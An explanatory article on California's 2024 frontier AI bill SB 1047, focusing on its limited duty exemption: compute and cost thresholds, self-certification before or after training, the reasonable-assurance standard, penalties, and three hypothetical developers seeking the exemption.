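# The limited duty exemption in California's SB 1047 and why it was dropped

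## What SB 1047 proposed and whom it covered

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill originally would have let developers avoid most of its duties for a model by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the model lacked the dangerous capabilities listed in the bill and would not come close to having them. Drafts called this a positive safety determination until April, when it became the limited duty exemption. An Assembly committee removed it in June.

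In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that propose or campaign for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, led the opposition.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, Senator Scott Wiener's office named attacks on critical infrastructure and novel biological weapons as the dangers of reckless development, and argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed. It conceded that the bill would not address all of AI's risks. Causing a catastrophe with an AI model is already a crime. But Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors at a town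 hall event, said the threat of prison will not stop a terrorist organisation, and that for some harms a prosecution afterwards comes too late. The bill therefore placed duties on developers that began before a model existed.

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

The bill identified models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and every adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Training compute increases with the size of the model and the amount of training data.

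The threshold was 10^26 operations. Under the bill, a "computing cluster" had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster, running at that capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical capacity and would take longer.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to decide which developers must report to the federal government. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes Wiener's further reason for choosing it. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute. The largest models of early 2024 had used only about 10^25 operations, and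 safety tests suggested that they showed warning signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet have them. Nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing, so he considered 10^26 a sensible starting point.

### The change of 5 June 2024

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability. The drafters foresaw that a fixed number of operations would go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The second criterion let the bill cover smaller models as training methods improved.

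The rule also made coverage hard to predict. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that critics feared the rule would eventually cover small developers whose models had only caught up with the leading models of 2024. Wiener accepted the point. Transformer quoted him as telling the town hall, "We're not looking to cover startups."

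The amended text of 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the equivalent-performance test with a cost threshold. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, and the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

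The new test made little difference at first but would have mattered more in later years. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, noted that July that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so a model that passed one test would generally pass the other. If the price of computing halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would have to perform about twice as many operations before any duty applied. If a startup matched the performance of a 2024-style 10^26 model with a tenth of the operations, the February text would have covered its model, but the June text would not. The old definition would therefore have covered cheaper models as the technology improved, while the new one would have continued to cover only the developers spending the most. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought that the switch from "or"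 to "and" severely weakened the bill. He seems right about the bill's future reach, though Wiener wanted that result.

### Critical harms and hazardous capabilities

Two of the bill's terms are easy to confuse. A critical harm is an event. The 5 June text listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
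- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model acting autonomously, in conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary intent, and that injures someone or steals or harms property;
- other grave threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A hazardous capability is a model's capability to enable one of these harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Wiener and the sponsors meant this comparison to excuse a model for repeating dangerous information that anyone could easily find elsewhere. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it too broad in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. A robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the definition, it argued, because the robot's maker could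 just as easily have used a knife.

The definition also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out, so a developer had to consider what its model could do after others changed it. The bill's term "post-training modification" covered further training, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software.

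### Derivative models

Once a company releases a model, other people copy and adapt it, so the bill needed a rule for who was responsible for the result. It defined a derivative model as a copy of a model, modified or not, or a model combined with other software. Most duties stayed with the developer of the original model.

The 5 June text used the amount of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, to decide when an adapted model counted as a new one. If fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing that went into the original, the result was no longer a derivative, and responsibility passed to whoever had done the fine-tuning. For an original trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25.

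Compute is a crude measure here too. The Assembly committee proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in June, but in its own analysis it doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety up to that point. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's guidance indicated that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, less than a ten-millionth of that amount, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Wiener's August amendments changed the threshold again, to $10 million worth of computing, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

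### What developers had to do

The duties below come from the 5 June text, the last version to contain the exemption. They applied to developers of covered models, except for derivative models and exempt models.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against misuse and theft, including theft of its weights by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to shut down every copy in its control. It also had to follow industry best practices and applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created.

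The developer's central duty was to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the model's risks throughout its life. The protocol had to describe tests for hazardous capabilities in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and specify the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. It also had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that the developer's safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 5 June amendments clarified that reasonable assurance did not require full or practical certainty. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not start training.

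After training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities under the protocol. Before release, it had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced to the model and its user, and pass on suitable requirements to those who built derivatives. Again, the developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

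Every year the developer had to review its protocol and send the Frontier Model Division a certificate of compliance, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior signed under penalty of perjury. The developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The bill also would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

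### Penalties

Only the state's Attorney General could sue under the act. A first violation carried a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and any later violation up to 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. Earlier drafts applied the same percentages to the whole cost of development except labour, a larger and less clearly defined amount.

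A court could also award damages or order the developer to delete the model, but deletion required actual harm to people or property, or an imminent threat to public safety. The civil penalties would not have applied to violations before 1 January 2026.

### The bill's versions and votes

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a log of the bill's progress, gives the dates and votes below. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what changed in later versions of the bill.

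| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote or main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | Covers models of 10^26 operations or similar performance |
| 20 March | Amended text | Rewords the similar-performance test |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 8 April | Amended text | Adopts a new definition of artificial intelligence |
| 16 April | Amended text | Renames the positive safety determination the limited duty exemption |
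| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 30 April | Amended text | Wiener's own amendments |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, and amended text | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Amended text | Adds the $100 million test and defines reasonable assurance |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 20 June | Amended text | Drops the limited duty exemption |
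| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 3 July | Amended text | Lets the Labor Commissioner sue as well as the Attorney General |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 19 August | Amended text | Drops the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty; adopts reasonable care |
| 22 August | Amended text | Last amendments, on the Assembly floor |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
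| 29 August | Senate floor, on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 3 September | Enrolled text | Final wording |
| 9 September | Presentation to the Governor | – |
| 29 September | Governor's decision | Veto |

### Why a size threshold catches harmless models

All these duties depended on how much compute was used to train a model, which is only indirect evidence of danger. Wiener himself wrote that compute predicts average performance well but performance on any individual task less well, and hazardous capabilities involve particular tasks, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The bill would have covered a model trained with 10^26 operations even if it could only forecast the weather, or if the training was so inefficient that the model was no more capable than smaller ones already known to be safe.

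The mismatch between model size and risk grows over time. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once models a thousand times larger existed. The committee also said that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause a critical harm. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made both complaints that spring, writing that the definition was too broad and too narrow because it equated size with risk.

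Any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. Raising it lets more dangerous models through, and lowering it burdens more harmless ones. Wiener treated 10^26 operations as the point where testing begins, which left open what should happen when a model above it turned out to be safe. Without an exemption, the developer would have had to keep maintaining a safety protocol and a shutdown capability, and filing yearly certificates, against dangers the model did not pose. The limited duty exemption lifted these requirements and let the developer judge whether the model was safe.

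## How the limited duty exemption worked

### The positive safety determination

The first draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's February text, required every developer of a covered model to determine before training "whether it can make a positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to conclude that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that reached this conclusion certified it to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's duties. Otherwise, the developer had to take on those duties before training, test the finished model, and then consider again whether it could make the determination.

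The February draft already offered relief at two points, before training and after it. Both options remained until June, but their rules were cruder at first. Before training, the developer compared its model with a harmless one using only benchmarks. The draft made no allowance for honest mistakes. Only the certification before training was made under penalty of perjury, so a developer that claimed relief after testing a finished model signed an ordinary statement of compliance.

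According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, amendments in March allowed a developer that had made a good-faith error to still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied in some other way.

By 8 April the California Legislature had also tightened the comparison, so that the new model could not have "greater general capability" than the harmless one. Benchmarks measure only some abilities, so a developer might train a model that scored badly on the usual tests but was just as able in other respects. The February draft had guarded against this in its definition of a covered model, which included models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar capability overall.

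### The amendments of 16 April

The April amendments renamed the mechanism and made the determination before training optional. In the California Legislature's marked-up text of 16 April, the clause's "shall" became "may" and its "required" became "authorized". A company trying to build the most capable model in the world could now go straight to the safety duties without first formally assessing whether the model would be harmless. The effect of the change was limited, because testing after training remained compulsory for any covered model without an exemption.

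The new name was more accurate, because the clause only relieved the developer of certain duties, while "positive safety determination" suggests that somebody has found a model to be safe. The amendments that changed the name also deleted the old term's definition, but they left the term itself in the clause on testing after training.

Another change that day made the determination easier by narrowing the "covered guidance" that a developer had to take into account. Until then, this had included the output of standards bodies and any safety standard commonly recognised by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector. The amended definition kept only guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division, and the industry's own best practices, and only where they concerned the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. A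 further change made signing riskier by extending the penalty of perjury to the certification after testing and to the yearly compliance certificate that developers without an exemption had to file.

### What a developer had to show

The last version of the exemption was in the California Legislature's 5 June text. It covered only original models, not derivatives. It applied if the developer could "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for post-training modifications.

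A model could fail this test without being dangerous. Suppose a developer measured how much a model would help an untrained person to make a pathogen. Let *h* be the level of help that counts as hazardous, *c* the highest level the model could reach after other people had modified it, and *m* the safety margin. The developer needed reasonable assurance that

*c* + *m* < *h*.

A model whose capability was just below the hazardous threshold did not qualify, because it came too close to having the hazardous capability. The bill gave no value for the threshold or the safety margin, and no method for estimating a model's capability. It left these to the developer, subject to whatever official guidance and industry practice might add.

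The effect of later modifications was probably the hardest to estimate. The bill's definition of a post-training modification had no upper limit. A developer could argue that it need not consider fine-tuning above the 25 percent threshold, because someone else would be responsible for the result. But the exemption clause did not mention that threshold, so a cautious lawyer would not have relied on this argument.

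### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable assurance"

Until June, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, records this wording in the bill that the Senate passed on 21 May. The "reasonable assurance" wording, and the proviso that assurance need not mean certainty, were added only after the bill reached the Assembly.

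Before 5 June, a developer had to "reasonably" exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. Excluding a possibility means showing that something cannot happen, so a critic could defeat the claim by describing one way in which it might. The word "reasonably" softened this test, but it was unclear how much. The later wording required reasonable assurance, which means having good grounds to believe that the capability is absent, and one imaginable exception does not defeat it. The old wording was also doubly cautious about near misses, because the developer had to exclude even the possibility that a model "may come close" to a hazardous capability. After the change, it needed assurance that the model "will not come close".

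Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, treated the change as a clarification. He had always read the bill as requiring reasonable assurance, in the sense used in other laws, and he wrote that this reading definitely applied now, whether or not it had been correct before. The earlier drafts give him some support, because they already used "reasonable assurance" for the safety and security protocol. But this also counts against him, because courts often presume that different phrases in one statute mean different things, so a developer had reason to fear that the exemption demanded more than the protocol did. The change removed that doubt by using the same phrase for both.

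To get the exemption, a developer had to give assurance that the model itself did not have a hazardous capability. Safeguards did little to support that assurance, since the developer had to allow for other people removing them. Without an exemption, a developer could admit that its model might have a hazardous capability and give assurance that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk.

### The new baseline for hazardous capabilities

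The 5 June amendments also changed what counted as a hazardous capability, and so what a developer had to rule out. Earlier drafts compared an attacker who had the model with one who had no access to covered models. The California Legislature's June text allowed the second attacker to use any covered model that qualified for the exemption, in addition to textbooks, search engines and noncovered models.

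Suppose several large but weak models are already on the market with exemptions, and another company trains one that gives an attacker exactly the same help. Under the old definition, the company had to consider how hard the attack would be for someone with no covered model, even though a real attacker could use one of the existing ones. The new definition took those existing models into account, and the company's model made the attack no easier than they did. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* credits Charles Foster with noticing that this made it harder to classify a capability as hazardous. Mowshowitz had worried that the old comparison could produce absurd results, and he welcomed the change. He described the new comparison as being with someone who had anything short of the state of the art.

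The fix made the definitions circular. Whether a model qualified for the exemption depended on whether it had a hazardous capability, which in turn depended on which models qualified. One way out is to assess models in the order they appear, so that each new one is compared with a settled baseline. But the baseline could then rise gradually. If every exempt model made some attack slightly easier than the last one had, but never "significantly" easier, a long enough series could make the attack far easier without any developer having had a hazardous capability to report. The safety margin would have slowed this rise, but nothing in the definition ruled it out.

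### The exemption before training

Because a developer cannot test a model before training it, the bill let developers compare a planned model with an existing one. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post about the bill's earlier wording, explained that a developer could argue its model would be strictly weaker than an existing model that either had an exemption or was clearly harmless and not covered by the bill. Once one developer had obtained an exemption at some level of capability, later developers could benefit from it.

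Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, the developer had to:

1. take account of all applicable guidance;
2. find a reference model, which could be a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or any model that already had an exemption;
3. conclude that the planned model would have lower performance than the reference model on all relevant benchmarks, and equal or lesser general capability;
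4. send the Frontier Model Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, that stated the basis for its conclusion.

The benchmark test in the third step survived the June amendments. The California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee reprinted the clause two weeks later in order to strike it out, and its copy has the benchmark test and the general-capability test side by side. They differ in strictness. If *s*ᵢ is a model's score on benchmark *i* and *g* its general capability, the planned model P had to satisfy, against the reference model R,

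*s*ᵢ(P) < *s*ᵢ(R) for every relevant *i*, and *g*(P) ≤ *g*(R).

A model could match its reference model in general capability, but it had to do worse on every benchmark. If it tied or slightly beat the reference on one benchmark out of twenty, it would not have qualified for the exemption, even if it did worse on the other nineteen.

The exemption did not make clear which benchmarks counted. It referred to benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the bill's definition of a covered model, but that subdivision had mentioned benchmarks only in its equivalent-performance test, which the June amendments removed. This looks like an oversight. A court could have used the earlier wording for guidance, or treated the benchmark test as having no effect and relied on general capability, a term the bill never defined.

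The bill gave the Frontier Model Division until 1 July 2026 to issue guidance on the thresholds and benchmarks for this exemption. The division had to consider how much computing power had been used to train models already identified as having, or lacking, hazardous capabilities, and any similar thresholds in federal law. It would then have reviewed the guidance at least every two years. But civil penalties could apply to violations from 1 January 2026, so a developer might have been exposed to penalties for six months without official benchmarks.

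The reference model had to be either already exempt or both noncovered and manifestly harmless, so being weaker than some larger model was not enough. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, praised the exemption as an excellent way to avoid burdening harmless models, since a developer behind the frontier of non-hazardous models only had to point that out. He also argued that a company spending $100 million on computing in 2026 would have had an exemption available, because someone else would already have trained a bigger model. That does not follow. If the bigger models all had hazardous capabilities, or if their developers had never sought exemptions, the company would have had nothing to compare its model with unless a noncovered model was at least as capable.

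Noncovered models would have become better references over time, as falling computing prices put larger models below the $100 million threshold. A noncovered model could support an exemption for a more expensive model if the noncovered one was manifestly harmless. "Manifestly" presumably meant that no one seriously disputed the model's harmlessness, though the bill did not define the word.

Exemptions could also form chains. One developer could certify a model by comparing it with a noncovered model, a second could use the first developer's model as a reference, and a third could use the second's. Each model had to be no more capable than the one before, but if the first exemption was wrong, every later one relied on a model that was not harmless. The bill did not require the first developer to warn the others, and it did not say what would happen to their exemptions.

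The certification had to give only the basis for the developer's determination. The bill set no deadline in days, and the developer had to file when it made the determination, which it could do only before training. The Frontier Model Division could charge a fee for a certification, publish summaries of what it received and advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but it had no power to approve or refuse an exemption. The California Assembly's privacy committee fairly described the mechanism as letting developers "self-certify".

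### The exemption after training

A developer that could not find a suitable reference model, or did not look for one, could still seek the exemption after training its model. It first had to fulfill the duties that applied before training. Once the model was trained, the developer had to test its capabilities well enough to find out whether the exemption applied.

The developer chose the tests. Its protocol, which it wrote before training, had to identify both the tests and the results that would provide reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. In effect the developer set its own examination and its own pass mark before it knew the score. The California Legislature's 5 June text required the protocol to describe in detail how the testing procedure:

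- used fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts who were trying to bring out the dangerous abilities;
- allowed for post-training modifications in general;
- included a reasonable safety margin;
- dealt with the possibility that someone might use the model itself to modify models or create another covered model, and produce hazardous capabilities that way.

The first item was demanding. A developer would have learned little about what its model could do by asking it about pathogens and recording its refusals. It needed skilled testers who would try to make the model fail, including by retraining it, connecting it to tools and removing its refusals. Accounting for modifications in general was more demanding still, because strangers would have years to work on a released model, while the experts might have only weeks. The last item, added late, on 16 April, covered a model that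 could not help with a weapon itself but could help build another model that would.

Setting the pass mark before training offered some protection against wishful thinking. A developer would find it awkward to call a score safe after having named it a failing one, especially since the Frontier Model Division held a copy of the protocol and the testing procedure had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat. But the developer could still modify its protocol, as long as it followed the procedure it had set out and sent the division the new version within 10 business days. The bill did not forbid changes between the end of training and the tests.

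The certification after training had to contain much more than the earlier one. Besides the basis for its determination, the developer had to give the specific methodology and results of its tests, and certify under penalty of perjury that it had complied with the whole section on developers' duties. It had to file within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after the model's commercial, public or widespread use began. The clause did not specify when the 90 days started, but the natural reading is that they ran from the determination. A developer that made its determination on 1 March and released the model on 1 April would have had until 1 May, because the 30-day limit came first. The public could have been using a model for up to 30 days before the state received any account of why it was exempt.

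The June text also seems to have required this filing from developers whose models failed. In the California Legislature's April version, the certification was due upon "making" an exemption. By June, it was due upon determining "if" an exemption applied, and it had to explain how the developer determined "whether" one did. On that reading, the Frontier Model Division would have received test results, including failures, for every covered model that did not already have an exemption. This would have made it much easier to judge whether developers were setting their pass marks too low.

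### The 30-day rule for good-faith errors

A developer could wrongly predict that an untrained model would qualify for the exemption. Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a developer that made this error in good faith would still count as having complied if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. Those duties included adopting a protocol and securing the weights.

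The rule helped a developer whose model turned out to be more capable than expected. The developer could admit the error, shut the model down, do the work it had put off, and then continue without a penalty for its original claim. But the deadline was counted from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error. A developer that learned of a hazardous capability on day 31, or from an outside researcher six months after release, could not use the rule.

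Such late discoveries were likely, because a developer whose model was exempted before training had no clear duty to check its prediction. The clause requiring capability tests applied only to models without that exemption. The 30-day rule did not require the developer to test the finished model, but it gave the developer a good reason to do so quickly, since a late discovery, unlike an early one, might not be forgivable.

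A developer that obtained its exemption after training was in a less certain position. The good-faith rule was in the subdivision on determinations made before training, and it treated the developer as complying only with "this subdivision". The clause on testing had no equivalent rule. Perhaps the drafters thought a developer that had tested a real model had less excuse for a mistake, but the result was strange, because a developer that investigated its model more had less protection if its determination was wrong.

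### When an exemption was unreasonable

For errors outside the 30-day rule, liability depended on whether the developer had been reasonable. A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption would still have been bound by the bill's duties, and would have been in breach from the start for training or releasing a covered model without the required safeguards. The Attorney General could then have sought the bill's civil penalties.

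An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had failed to take account of reasonably foreseeable risks of harm, or of weaknesses in capability testing, that led to an inaccurate determination. The rule therefore did not cover a developer that ran poor tests on a model that really was harmless, because its determination was accurate. It also did not cover a developer that made an error after considering everything it could be expected to foresee. The amendments of 16 April clarified that an error reported in good faith within the 30 days did not make an exemption unreasonable.

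Under the bill, a risk or a weakness in testing was foreseeable if any of the following had already identified it by the time the developer released its model: another developer of a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standard-setting or testing organisation that either agency cited.

Tying foreseeability to what others had already found gave developers a fairly concrete standard. If a testing organisation had shown that a common test for cyberattack skills missed what models could do with better tools, and the Frontier Model Division had cited its work, a developer could not rely on that test and later claim the problem was unforeseeable. But two features of the rule were harsh. First, a developer that claimed the exemption before training had to answer for everything identified up to release, possibly many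 months later, so an exemption that was reasonable when signed could become unreasonable while the model was in training. Second, another developer's discovery counted even if it had never been made public. A court might have hesitated to blame a company for ignoring a rival's secret test results, but the wording would have allowed it.

The Frontier Model Division could also have influenced how juries saw these cases. The bill required it to draft model jury instructions for violations of the section, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt. In drafting them, the division had to consider, among other factors, how carefully the developer had investigated, documented and measured its model's risks, given the state of the art, which would have favored a developer with extensive test records over one that had simply avoided harm so far.

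A developer could also reasonably claim an exemption and turn out to be wrong. Suppose it had considered every known risk, certified its model, and learned a year later of a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen. The bill implied that the developer had done nothing wrong up to that point, but it did not say what happened next and had no procedure for withdrawing an exemption. However, the exemption applied only if the developer could provide reasonable assurance, and a developer that knew of the ability could no longer do so. The exemption would therefore probably have lapsed, and the full duties would have applied from then on.

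### Which duties the exemption lifted

The word "limited" was accurate: some duties remained. The table shows which ones applied under the 5 June text.

| Duty | No exemption | Exemption before training | Exemption after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a protocol | Yes | No | Until the exemption |
| Test capabilities after training | Yes | No | Yes, to obtain the exemption |
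| Adopt safeguards before release | Yes | No | No, if exempt by then |
| Certify compliance every year | Yes | No | No, once exempt |
| Re-evaluate safeguards and capabilities periodically | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, but fewer kinds | Yes, but fewer kinds |
| Publish prices for commercial access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An exemption claimed before training spared the developer almost all of the bill's duties. By the time a developer could claim one after training, it had already put the security, shutdown capability and protocol in place and run the tests. The later exemption relieved it only of keeping these up, adding safeguards for release and certifying compliance each year. Developers would therefore have had a strong incentive to claim the exemption early, when they knew least about the model.

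The California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee wrote that an exempt model was not subject to any of the bill's downstream requirements. That was nearly right, although some light duties remained. One was periodic re-evaluation, which applied to every original covered model. It mainly concerned the procedures and safeguards that the developer had adopted under the bill, and a developer that was exempt before training might have adopted none. Because the clause also mentioned the model's capabilities, such a developer could still have been required to reconsider those. This was the closest the bill came to making the developer check its own prediction.

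The bill listed four kinds of reportable incident, and the February draft applied all four to exempt models. By 8 April, the theft or escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of controls no longer counted if the model was exempt. That left unauthorised use of a model's hazardous capability, and autonomous behaviour by a model that materially raised the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. A correctly exempted model had no hazardous capability, so a developer that reported unauthorised use of one would have been admitting to the state that its certification was wrong.

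## Three hypothetical developers who apply for the exemption

The exemption's value to a developer depended on how its model compared with those already on the market. The three companies below and their figures are invented, but the rules are those of the 5 June text. All three companies train their models after 1 January 2026, when civil penalties could begin.

Developer A spends $300 million on 3 × 10^26 operations to train the most capable general model so far. Developer B starts a year later, when computing is cheaper, and spends $120 million on 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a weaker one. Developer C pays the same price per operation as B and spends $160 million on 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model on DNA and protein sequences. C's model cannot hold a conversation or write code.

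| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to an exemption | Only after training | Before training, if a stronger model is exempt | Before training, on a literal reading |
| First document to file | Safety and security protocol, before training | Certification of exemption, before training | Certification of exemption, before training |
| Later filing | Certification with test results | None, unless an incident occurs | None, unless an incident occurs |
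| Main duties during training | Security, shutdown capability, protocol | None | None |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $30 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $90 million | $36 million | $48 million |

Each penalty is the maximum the bill allowed, either 10 or 30 percent of the company's computing costs. The bill did not define what counted as one violation. If a court treated a missing protocol and a missing shutdown capability as separate violations, Company A could have owed $30 million for one and $90 million for the other.

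### Developer A: the most capable model

Developer A cannot claim the exemption before training, because it would need a reference model at least as capable as its own and none exists. If it plans to start training on 2 March 2026, by then it must have secured its systems, built a way to shut the model down, and written a protocol that includes tests and pass marks. It must also have put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol and sent a copy to the Frontier Model Division.

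A finishes training its model on 31 August, spends September testing it with outside experts, and concludes on 1 October that it qualifies. If A uses the model only inside the company until February, the 90-day limit sets the deadline, so the certification is due on 30 December. A's earlier duties seem to end well before that, because they lasted only until the model was "the subject of" an exemption. The California Legislature's definition made the exemption depend on the assurance a developer could give and contained no filing requirement. On that reading, A could relax the protection of its weights in October and explain why at the end of December.

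If the tests go badly, A keeps all its duties and must add safeguards before release. Each year, a senior officer must also sign, under penalty of perjury, a certificate that describes the nature and magnitude of the model's hazardous capabilities and assesses the risk that following the protocol will not prevent harm.

A failed test would matter most if A wanted to publish the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and block requests, but it cannot do either for copies that others have downloaded. In practice, a developer would have needed an exemption to publish the weights of a covered model.

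### Developer B: a weaker general model

If A's model is exempt, B can use it as a reference. B predicts that its own model will score lower on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability, certifies this to the Frontier Model Division, and starts training. B doesn't need a protocol or tests and has only the light duties of an exempt developer.

B first has to find out that A's model is exempt. The bill created no public register of exemptions. The division had to publish a summary of developers' certifications each year, but it didn't have to name exempt models, so B might have to ask a competitor.

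B also has to predict how capable its model will be, and using half as much computing power as A does not guarantee a weaker result. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, speculatively estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and only 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and Grok 4 scores 147. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, but there is no sign that using roughly eight times the computing power put Grok 4 ahead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. If B has better methods than A, its model could beat A's on some benchmark despite using less computing power. B would then have 30 days from the end of training to report its mistake and stop using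 the model.

If A's model fails its tests, B needs a different reference. By 2026 it might have found one among noncovered models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released that April with downloadable weights, took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, less than a tenth of the bill's threshold. It scores 149.7 on the index, more than Grok 4. A company planning a model as capable as Grok 4 could have tried to use DeepSeek's as its reference. It would have had to show that the reference "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, which becomes harder to argue as small models improve.

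If B finds no suitable reference, it has to take on the full set of duties before training, as A does, even though its model is probably less dangerous than A's.

### Developer C: a biological model

The comparison before training works badly for C, because general capability predicts a specific danger poorly. Suppose we give each model two scores out of 100, one for general capability and one for how much it helps someone design a dangerous virus. A score of 50 on the second scale counts as hazardous.

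| | General capability | Help with designing a virus |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 90 | 20 |
| C's model | 5 | 70 |

C's model is far less capable overall than A's. It would also do worse on every benchmark if the relevant ones were the common tests of general performance that earlier drafts mentioned, as seems likely. A model that reads only DNA and protein sequences would fail exams in law or mathematics. C could therefore pass both parts of the comparison even if its model were well over the hazardous level, and nobody would have tested what the model could do with a virus.

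C would still have been taking a legal risk. The bill's definition of the exemption called for reasonable assurance, but its clause on exemptions before training let a developer determine that a model qualified if it passed the comparison. A court could have treated the comparison as sufficient or required reasonable assurance as well. Requiring both fits the bill's purpose better and would have excluded C. But accepting the comparison alone fits the clause's practical role, since a developer that needed separate evidence of safety would gain little from the comparison.

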